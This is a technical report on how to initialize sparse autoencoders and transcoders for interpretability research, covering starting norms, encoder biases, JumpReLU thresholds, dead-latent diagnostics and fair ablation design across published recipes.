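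The encoder figure partly reflects that some rows change little during training. From a random start, the encoder rows of many latents that didn't come to resemble a neuron stayed close to their initial values throughout. The decoder figure is better evidence because those directions started at zero and had to be learned. It shows that the encoder's initialization can determine what a transcoder learns, but not that latents resembling neurons are better.

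In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones, as *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes. The latent has one encoder row but a separate decoder vector for each output layer, so there is no single decoder direction for the encoder to copy. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which trains a cross-layer transcoder on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, relies on other protection against dead latents. It lowers the number of active latents per token from 3,600 to 360 over about the first quarter of training, so many more latents receive gradients early on. It also uses an auxiliary loss to train latents that still stop activating.

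Crosscoders can use the transpose because they reconstruct the same activations they read. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares Gemma 2 2B with its chat-tuned version, using 73,728 latents that each have an encoder row and a decoder direction for both models. The decoder starts as the encoder's transpose, and each latent starts with the same weights for both models. Every latent therefore begins as a shared feature, and any difference between the models comes from training rather than from random initialization. This suits a study that looks for features unique to the chat model.

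## Setting the starting norms and the encoder bias

Initializing the encoder as the decoder's transpose sets the direction of each latent's encoder and decoder weights, but not their norms. If the norms are too large, the first reconstructions overshoot. In the three-latent example, overlapping ReLU latents produced a reconstruction twice the size of the centered input, and in a real dictionary tens of thousands of latents can overlap this way.

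### How long the first reconstruction is

Suppose the decoder directions are random, the encoder is their transpose up to scale, and the encoder bias is zero. Let c be the length of an encoder row times the length of a decoder direction, and let x̃ be the encoder's input vector. Let S be the sum, over all active latents, of the squared cosine between the latent's decoder direction and x̃.

The active latents' contributions along x̃ add up to cS times its length. Their perpendicular parts point in random directions and partly cancel, which leaves about c√S times its length. Leaving out the decoder bias, this gives

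reconstruction length / input length ≈ c√(S² + S)

squared error / squared input length ≈ (1 − cS)² + c²S

With k active latents, S is k times their average squared cosine. That average is 1/d for random directions, so S is k/d when ReLU simply keeps the positive half of the dictionary. TopK keeps the best-aligned latents, whose squared cosines are much larger. For 131,072 latents in 768 dimensions, with all vectors of length one:

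| Active latents | S | Reconstruction length / input length | Squared error / squared input length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 (ReLU) | 85 | 86 | 7,200 |
| 1,024 (TopK) | 10.2 | 10.7 | 95 |
| 32 (TopK) | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

So the problem mainly affects SAEs that start with many active latents. The calculation requires only random directions, so it holds for any activations, with or without a large mean.

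The error is lowest at c = 1/(1 + S), where it equals 1/(1 + S). This c is smaller than the one that gives the reconstruction the right length, because part of that length is noise.

### Rules for the norms

The simplest rule is to give every decoder direction and encoder row a length of one. *Gemma Scope* does this and keeps the decoder directions at that length throughout training. Gao and colleagues also use decoder directions of length one, but in their TopK SAEs they scale the encoder so that the initial reconstructions have the same length as the inputs.

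Anthropic's April 2024 recipe gives all decoder directions the same length, between 0.05 and 1, and copies them into the encoder without rescaling. The team suggests 0.1 for most cases and says it chose these values in an unprincipled way. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, uses a length of √(2d/n) for both encoder and decoder directions. This makes cS equal to one when half of the latents are active.

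Anthropic's January 2025 recipe draws each decoder entry uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, which gives directions of length about 0.58, and sets

W_enc = (d/n) W_decᵀ

The first version of that page gave the range as ±1/n, where n was the input dimension. In 768 dimensions, code using this range would initialize the decoder directions 28 times too short. For transcoders, the recipe draws the encoder separately, with entries between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is this report's symbol for the number of latents.

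The next table applies these rules to 131,072 latents in 768 dimensions. For the rule from Gao and colleagues, it assumes k = 32. For the other rules, it assumes that half of the latents are active, with no bias or threshold.

| Rule | Decoder length | Encoder length | Reconstruction length / input length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope* | 1 | 1 | 86 |
| Gao and colleagues | 1 | 1.04 | 1 |
| Anthropic, April 2024, at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
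| He and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | 0.58 | 0.0034 | 0.17 |

A length of 0.1 suits this dictionary almost perfectly, but with a million latents the same length makes the first reconstructions about seven times too long. Anthropic noticed in April 2024 that the starting error rose with dictionary size and said its initialization could be improved. The factor d/n in the January 2025 recipe removes this growth.

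He and colleagues write that their initialization gives a reconstruction loss near zero, but the formula does not support so low a loss. With half of the latents active, the squared error would be 25% of the squared input norm for their 32,768-latent SAEs and 6% for their 131,072-latent ones. Their training begins with 4,096 active latents, which raises the error to about 26% and 48%, respectively.

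Their group now recommends, in its OpenMOSS library, trying a grid of encoder and decoder scales and keeping whichever gives the lowest initial error. The formula already gives the best scale for random directions, so the search is more useful when the directions come from data or from the activations' main subspace, where the cosines are larger and the best scale is therefore smaller.

### Why matching the input norm made no difference

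Of these rules for the starting scale, only the one from Gao and colleagues has a published ablation. On GPT-2 small, with about 131,000 latents and k = 32, matching the reconstruction's length to the input's had no effect when the encoder started as the decoder's transpose, and did slight harm when it didn't.

The formula suggests this is because vectors of length one already give reconstructions 0.96 times as long as the input at these settings, leaving little to correct. The comparison was probably with PyTorch's default encoder length of about 0.58, which the researchers used for their baseline models. That length gives a starting error of 0.63, slightly lower than the 0.79 from matching the norms. If the encoder and decoder directions are unrelated, the reconstruction is pure noise, and making it as long as the input raises the starting error from about 1.2 to 2.

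This result is therefore weak evidence about SAEs that start with half of their latents active. But a large overshoot doesn't necessarily ruin training there either. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, starting from vectors of length one. By the formula, the first reconstructions would be about 19 times too long, yet these SAEs ended with few dead latents. The learning rate started at a tenth of its final value and rose over the first 1,000 steps, which may have made the correction more gradual.

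### How the split between encoder and decoder affects learning

Doubling the encoder and halving the decoder leaves the reconstruction unchanged but changes how fast their vectors rotate during training. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate per step, regardless of its size, so short vectors change direction faster than long ones.

The January 2025 recipe is an extreme case of this. With 131,072 latents in 768 dimensions, a typical encoder weight starts at about 0.00012, while Anthropic's default learning rate is 0.0002. The first Adam step can therefore change an encoder row by more than its own length. Anthropic doesn't discuss this, and it varies the learning rate with run size. A warm-up is worth considering when using the default rate at this size, because the encoder may otherwise keep little of the direction it copied from the decoder.

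### Three choices for the encoder bias

The encoder bias usually starts at zero, but Stevens uses Kaiming initialization. If this means PyTorch's default range of ±1/√d, it is practically the same as starting at zero, because the bias is tiny compared with the pre-activations of inputs scaled to length √d.

A second option is to set each latent's encoder bias to the negative of its mean pre-activation, measured on a sample. For an encoder that reads x directly, this is −w_i · μ, the centered start for separate biases. OpenMOSS recommends setting the encoder bias from the mean pre-activation but doesn't specify the sign in its documentation. The sign has to be negative, because adding the mean would double the shift.

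The third choice is Anthropic's January 2025 rule. It examines a subset of the data and gives each latent whatever bias makes it fire on a share 10,000/n of inputs, so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input. To apply it:

1. Compute the latent's pre-activations on the sample without a bias.
2. Find the value that a share 10,000/n of them exceed.
3. Set the bias to the latent's threshold minus that value. With ReLU, the threshold is zero.

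For 131,072 latents, the target share is 7.6%. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.43 standard deviations 7.6% of the time. If σ_i is the standard deviation of the latent's pre-activation and θ its threshold, the bias is therefore

b_i = θ − w_i · μ − 1.43 σ_i

Adding this to w_i · x gives θ + w_i · (x − μ) − 1.43 σ_i. The activation mean cancels out, so the latent's average pre-activation is 1.43 standard deviations below its threshold. Simon and colleagues also note that the rule implicitly accounts for the mean.

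In the toy case with one large dimension, one latent had a shift of +10 and another a shift of −10, and both had signals with a standard deviation of about 1. With ReLU, the rule gives them biases of −11.43 and +8.57. Both latents then fire on 7.6% of inputs, whereas before the first fired on every input and the second was dead.

The target depends strongly on dictionary size:

| Latents | Target firing rate | Average pre-activation relative to the threshold, in standard deviations | Firings per latent in a batch of 32,768 |
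|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 61% | +0.28 | 20,000 |
| 32,768 | 31% | −0.51 | 10,000 |
| 131,072 | 7.6% | −1.43 | 2,500 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.95% | −2.34 | 313 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.06% | −3.24 | 20 |

A dictionary with fewer than 10,000 latents can't meet the target. Very large dictionaries need a large sample. With 16 million latents, only about six out of 10,000 inputs should activate a given latent, which is too few to place the cutoff accurately.

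### What a target firing rate adds to centering

With centering alone, a latent with a symmetric signal fires on half of all inputs. A negative encoder bias lowers that rate, which helps control the first reconstructions. With ReLU, vectors of length one, and 131,072 latents in 768 dimensions, the bias reduces the overshoot from a factor of 86 to about 13, because fewer latents fire and those that do have lower activations.

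The rule should also be less sensitive to extreme tokens than the arithmetic mean is, because a few very large activations barely change the value that 7.6% of pre-activations exceed.

The rule also compensates for activations that vary in only a few directions, since a latent with a weak signal gets a bias suited to that signal and fires as often as the others. This works for ReLU and JumpReLU, but under TopK a latent with a weak signal still has to outrank latents with strong signals, so the rule wouldn't be enough for a case like Evo1.

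Ten thousand active latents are far more than a finished SAE should have, but a dense start lets more latents learn before they compete. Anthropic raises its sparsity penalty from zero over all of training. He et al. found that when they fixed k from the start, some latents didn't fire until halfway through training, so they lower k gradually over the first 10% of steps. In *SynthSAEBench*, dead latents weren't a problem for ordinary L1 SAEs as long as the penalty rose gradually at first.

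Anthropic sets the firing rate only at initialization, and training can then change it. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses Group Bias Adaptation, which keeps adjusting each latent's bias during training so that the latent fires near a target frequency. Some features are much more common than others, so the method divides the latents into groups with different targets. A single target is less of a problem at initialization, when no latent represents anything yet.

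### Starting thresholds for JumpReLU

A JumpReLU SAE needs a starting threshold for every latent and a bandwidth. The bandwidth is the width of the window around the threshold in which a pre-activation gives the threshold a gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues set both the starting threshold and the bandwidth to 0.001 and report that these values worked on models from a single layer up to Gemma 2 9B. *Gemma Scope* uses the same values.

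Both scale the activations to a mean squared length of one, and the numbers are meaningful only at that scale. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, so the pre-activations of a latent with an encoder row of length one start with a standard deviation of about 0.017. The threshold is then only 0.06 standard deviations above zero, and about 48% of latents fire on a given input. About 2.4% of pre-activations fall within the window.

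Scaling the inputs to length √d instead, as Anthropic does, makes the pre-activations 60 times as large. Only about one in 2,500 of them would then fall within a bandwidth of 0.001. *Gemma Scope* warns that too narrow a bandwidth makes the gradient so noisy that the thresholds fail to train. The equivalent value for both settings at this scale is 0.06.

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe uses a bandwidth of 2 and starts t, the logarithm of the threshold, at 0.1, so the threshold starts at e^0.1, or about 1.1. With 131,072 latents in 768 dimensions, the pre-activations have a standard deviation of 0.0034, and the biases centre them just below the threshold. Every pre-activation therefore starts inside the bandwidth window around its threshold, so every threshold gets a gradient whether or not its latent fires.

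But this threshold also undoes the effect of the small encoder. JumpReLU passes on the whole pre-activation, including the bias, so each of the 10,000 firing latents has an activation of at least 1.1. This makes the first reconstructions about 16 times the right length. If Anthropic meant a threshold of 0.1, they would be about 1.4 times the right length. In 4,096 dimensions, these ratios fall to about 2.9 and 0.3, so neither threshold gives the right length at every size. Anyone copying the recipe should measure the first reconstructions and rescale the decoder if necessary.

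### Which choices researchers have tested

Apart from the encoder scale, most published ablations test constraints and biases rather than starting values. Gao and colleagues found that resetting each decoder direction to length one after every step slightly lowered the error of TopK SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw no change in the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity when they dropped this constraint from JumpReLU SAEs, though they hadn't fully explored the consequences.

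Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tested whether subtracting the decoder bias from the input helps, which amounts to comparing the shared and separate bias designs. It either made no difference or helped slightly, depending on the model, site and layer. They give no figures, and they worked on language models, where a large activation mean is less often a problem.

The main evidence on the encoder bias is the TopK test by Gao and colleagues, in which removing b_enc left the final error unchanged and slightly slowed convergence. Under TopK, k latents fire with or without the bias, so the test doesn't show that the bias is unimportant for ReLU or JumpReLU, where it helps determine how many latents fire.

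*Gemma Scope* chose its bandwidth by testing several values across layers and sites, but reports no such comparison for the starting threshold. He et al. and OpenMOSS recommend their scales and biases without ablations. Anthropic says it has not extensively ablated its January 2025 setup, but believes the firing-rate rule is important for avoiding dead latents.

That rule most needs its own test, because the same recipe also penalizes latents that don't fire, and this penalty could account for much of the benefit. Training with each of the three encoder biases, with and without the penalty, would separate the two effects. The comparison should include a layer with a high γ, where a zero bias leaves many latents dead at the start.

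## Checking a start before and during training

One forward pass over held-out tokens exposes most bad starts before training begins, and it costs far less than a failed run. The measurements behind the earlier choices fit into one procedure:

1. Sample activations from many different texts (or images, or proteins).
2. Normalize each token, then compute the effective rank and γ, the length of the mean relative to the variation around it.
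3. Compare the mean and the geometric median of the raw activations.
4. Build the SAE with starting values that suit these results.
5. Count the latents that never fire on 100,000 held-out tokens, before any gradient step.
6. Start training, and keep the results of the count for later comparison.

### An invented layer, step by step

This example uses an invented layer with 1,024 dimensions. The planned TopK SAE has 8,192 latents and k = 64. About 98% of the tokens lie around a centre of length 40, with a variation ‖σ‖ of 8 spread evenly over 400 directions. The other 2% are spikes of length 3,000, all in one direction perpendicular to the centre. The person running the checks doesn't know how the tokens are distributed and sees only the measurements.

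The sample has 50,000 tokens, plus a separate 100,000 for the count. A geometric median needs only about 500 tokens, but the effective rank needs many more tokens than there are dimensions, because 500 points can't vary in more than 499 directions. The sample should also contain no infinite or missing values, and this one has none. Borobia and colleagues lost two of their 24 planned runs because activations at layer 18 of Gemma 3 overflowed float16, a number format whose largest finite value is 65,504.

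The raw γ is only 0.17, but per-token normalization raises it to 3.5. At that value, the TopK formula predicts that with a zero bias, almost 90% of latents will start dead. The effective rank is about 39, or 3.8% of the dimensions, above the 2% limit. With these values, the SAE needs centering but not whitening or a subspace start.

The mean has length 72 and the geometric median has length 40, with a cosine of 0.55 between them. A disagreement this large means that a few extreme tokens are distorting the mean. The mean is 60 away from the centre of the ordinary tokens, while the origin is 40 away, so starting the bias at the mean would be worse than starting it at zero. The bias therefore starts at the geometric median.

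The library in this example has separate encoder and decoder biases. The first build sets b_dec to the geometric median and leaves b_enc at zero. About 94% of latents are dead in the first count, with 10% never positive and 84% sometimes positive but never in the top k. An SAE with no centering would give the same result, so the encoder's input must still contain the offset. Setting b_enc to −W_enc b_dec corrects this, and there are no dead latents in a second count.

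Simon and colleagues recommend centering alone when it leaves fewer than 5% of latents dead at the start, and whitening otherwise. This layer falls below that threshold, so centering is enough. The spikes are left out of the training data because they account for more than 99.9% of the squared distance from the centre. An SAE trained with them included would learn mostly about the spikes, and its normalized error would barely reflect how well it reconstructs ordinary tokens.

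### What to record at step zero

The count should run through the same code as training, with the same input scaling and number format, because a mistake in either can undo a well-chosen bias. For each latent, it should save the largest pre-activation and the number of times the latent fired. Together, these show whether a latent that never fired had no positive pre-activation or was outranked by other latents. The firing counts also identify latents that fire on nearly every input, which is another sign of an offset. The same pass gives the length and error of the first reconstructions.

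With 8,192 latents and k = 64, 100,000 tokens are plenty for counting silent latents, since the average latent fires about 780 times. With about a million latents and k = 32, the average latent fires only about three times, and about 5% would stay silent by chance even if all were equally active. Using at least 10n/k tokens, where n is the number of latents, makes this rare. In this case, that is about 330,000 tokens.

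### Reading the dead-latent curve

The logged number of dead latents can be misleading for the first few hundred steps. Training software usually counts a latent as dead only after it has failed to activate on a set number of inputs in a row, so latents that were dead from the start are counted late. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, used a limit of 5 million inputs and batches of 8,192. With these settings and a counter that starts at zero, no latent can be logged as dead before step 610. If most latents start dead, the logged number then jumps, as if many had died early in training. A count taken at step zero shows whether they were dead from the start.

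A real early spike in dead latents that then declines is common and often harmless. Gao and colleagues saw one even with a matched encoder and AuxK. In an uncentered SAE, however, the total number of dead latents can hide collateral death, in which the pre-activations of live latents fall below zero while outranked latents revive. Plotting outranked and permanently negative latents separately shows this.

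A high plateau suggests an uncentered start if most of the latents that remain dead were never positive at step zero. One can confirm this by checking that the largest pre-activations of these latents have barely moved and that the bias b is still far from the center c (measured by ‖c − b‖/‖c‖). If all this holds, restarting with a centered bias is better than waiting, since most latents in high-γ runs stayed dead even after 2 million steps.

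A plateau alone is not enough for this diagnosis. MacMillan and Ouellette trained TopK SAEs on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, with k from 16 to 256 and dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 latents. Dead latents revived more slowly when k was low, particularly in large dictionaries. Some of the sparsest SAEs never reached 90% live latents, even with AuxK and a dataset of 2.39 billion activations.

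Either strong competition for a few places in the top k or an offset could explain this. With 16,384 latents and γ = 5, the TopK formula predicts that 99% of latents are dead at the start for k = 16 and 90% for k = 256, so an uncentered start would also hurt the sparsest SAEs most. MacMillan and Ouellette don't report γ or how many latents were dead at step zero. Either number would help distinguish the two explanations.

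### Latents that die after a good start

According to Simon and colleagues, latents that are alive at step zero can still die during training because of a high learning rate, a strong sparsity penalty or stale optimizer momentum.

At a high learning rate, a latent can overshoot early in training and collapse to zero. Simon and colleagues support this with their learning-rate sweep at γ = 40, in which the share of dead latents ranged from near zero to over 90%. But the centered SAEs had few dead latents at every rate, so the sweep is weak evidence that a high rate kills latents after a good start. The uncentered SAEs did best at the highest rate, probably because their bias reached the mean sooner. So if lowering the rate prevents deaths, the rate was probably too high, but if raising it revives latents, the bias is probably still moving toward the mean.

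The evidence is clearer for a strong L1 penalty, which killed most latents in the centered SAE on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Lowering k during training can also kill latents in a TopK SAE. Latents should die as the penalty rises or as k falls. Decode Research advises raising the L1 penalty slowly to avoid dead latents, and its sample configuration for SAELens raises it over the first 5% of training.

Ghost gradients, the rescue method that uses an exponential in place of ReLU, can also help diagnose the cause of deaths. Simon and colleagues found that the method partly helps against deaths during training but not against those caused by an offset. They suspect the exponential makes the gradient too small when pre-activations are very negative. For example, the exponential's gradient is about 0.00005 at a pre-activation of −10.

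Stale momentum in Adam, which SparseAdam avoids, can silence a latent again just after it fires for the first time in a long while. Logging how long each latent was silent before it fired, and whether it fired again afterward, can help detect this. The trainer in OpenMOSS's library already counts the tokens since each latent last fired.

| Cause | Dead at step zero | Typical pattern | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
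| Uncentered start | Many | Encoder rows of dead latents point away from the offset | Restart with a centered bias |
| High learning rate | Few | Deaths come early | Repeat at a lower rate |
| Strong sparsity penalty | Few | Deaths follow the penalty or the fall in k | Repeat with a weaker penalty or slower schedule |
| Stale momentum | Few | Latents fire once after a long gap, then stop | Repeat with SparseAdam |

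Each repeat should use the same seed and starting values, so that only the suspected cause changes.

### What current software and papers do

Published recipes differ most in how they treat the activation mean. The table also includes Anthropic's January 2025 setup, by Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, and the OpenAI recipe by Gao and colleagues.

| Recipe | Activation mean at the start | Encoder weights | Protection during training |
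|---|---|---|---|
| SAELens | Not removed; b_dec starts at zero | Copied from the decoder | Gradual rise of the sparsity penalty |
| OpenMOSS, recommended settings | b_dec at the geometric median, b_enc from mean pre-activations | Scale from a grid search | AuxK; optional warm-up of k or L1 |
| Gao and colleagues | Shared bias at the geometric median | Copied and rescaled | AuxK |
| Conerly and colleagues | b_enc from a target firing rate, b_dec at zero | Copied and rescaled | Penalty on silent latents |
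| *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* | Not removed; shared bias starts at zero | Tied to the decoder | Resampling every 1,000 steps |
| Borobia and colleagues | Removed by standardizing the inputs | Untied | Resampling every 2,000 steps |

SAELens once offered other starting values for b_dec, but its developers removed them along with other rarely used options. Its `apply_b_dec_to_input` setting has no effect while b_dec is zero, so users training on a high-γ layer have to set b_dec after building the SAE. They also have to set b_enc if `apply_b_dec_to_input` is off. The sample configurations scale the inputs by their average length, which shrinks the mean and the variation by the same factor, so the raw γ doesn't change.

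Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe could mean a starting threshold of either 1.1 or 0.1. Decode Research's SAELens example for matching that recipe uses 0.1.

For the original JumpReLU loss, the example sets both the threshold and the bandwidth to 0.01, with 1,024-dimensional inputs. If the scaling gives those inputs an average length of √d, the published value of 0.001 is equivalent to about 0.03 here, so the example's bandwidth is narrower than the original. This may be one reason why Decode Research finds that the setup needs at least 2 billion tokens, and why it suggests a wider bandwidth if L0 doesn't fall.

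OpenMOSS kept the same recommendations when it renamed its library from Language-Model-SAEs to Llamascopium. Users must select these settings themselves, so an SAE from this library may not start centered.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* starts from raw activations and a zero bias, which is reasonable for the language models it covers if their γ is low. Its resampling switches off when more than 80% of latents are dead. On a layer like AlphaFold3's, where 99% of latents start dead, this method would neither center the input nor resample them.

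Borobia and colleagues subtract the mean of 50,000 activations and divide each dimension by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is risky when a few tokens have extreme activations, but the division can shrink the resulting offset if the spikes lie along a single dimension. In the invented layer, that dimension would have a standard deviation of 420, so the false offset of 60 would shrink to 0.14, while the ordinary variation in the other dimensions would grow to a standard deviation of about 1. The drawback is that an error measured on standardized inputs no longer weights the original dimensions by their variance.

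### Designing a fair ablation

A test of whether the bias should start at the geometric median or at zero needs two groups of SAEs that differ only in that starting value and in learning rate. Each group needs its own learning rate because a rate that suits one start may not suit the other. Simon and colleagues swept rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 for each SAE and kept the run with the lowest reconstruction error. If the best rate lies at the edge of the sweep, the sweep should be wider. Choosing the rate on one seed and comparing the starts on others prevents a lucky run from deciding the result.

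*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* used one learning-rate schedule for every architecture, so some of the differences it reported between architectures could come from the schedule. It averaged most results over three seeds and a few over two. Simon and colleagues used ten seeds for their main synthetic curves, which is easier with small SAEs.

If both starts use the same set of seeds, latent i begins with the same random encoder row in each pair of SAEs, so one can identify the latents that centering keeps alive. To test whether those latents contribute anything, one can switch them off in the centered SAE and measure how much the error rises. Comparing the learned directions of the two SAEs requires different seeds, however, because directions can look similar just because they started from the same random values.

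Comparing the errors of different starts also requires equal L0. TopK ensures this, but with ReLU or JumpReLU each start has to be trained at several penalty strengths to get matching values. Simon and colleagues missed their target L0 on several high-γ models. BatchTopK fixes the average L0 over a batch, but SAELens converts these SAEs to JumpReLU for use after training, so their L0 needs to be checked on held-out data.

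Rescue methods such as AuxK and resampling can hide the effect of a starting value, so the comparison should include runs with and without them, on at least one layer with a low γ and one with a high γ. Recording the error throughout training shows whether the better start lowers the final error or only reaches the same error sooner.

An SAE with fewer dead latents can still be worse overall. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, an SAE whose decoder directions each used only 7 of 512 dimensions had fewer dead latents than an ordinary SAE (0.1% compared with 0.6%), but its relative reconstruction error was higher (0.54 compared with 0.34). Two language models that weren't told which SAE each latent came from also rated its latents as less coherent (2.8 out of 5 compared with 3.6).

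That rating procedure would suit an ablation of starting values, because it balanced the sample by how often latents fire. But it used only 25 latents per SAE, so it could reliably detect only differences of about half a point or more. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take at least 170 latents per SAE.

Feature-quality measures need a baseline too. MacMillan and Ouellette trained an SAE on a copy of GraphCast with random weights and found that the SAE's latents also followed daily and yearly cycles, because the weather data themselves do. Such cycles alone therefore don't show that the latents reflect something the network learned.

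Tests based on known concepts can also give an SAE a lower score for having more live latents. The best single latent for tropical cyclones came from a dictionary of intermediate size and reached an F1 score of 0.48. MacMillan and Ouellette suspect that larger dictionaries split cyclones into several latents, perhaps one for each region. A better start that keeps more latents alive could cause the same split, so the test should also score small groups of latents together.
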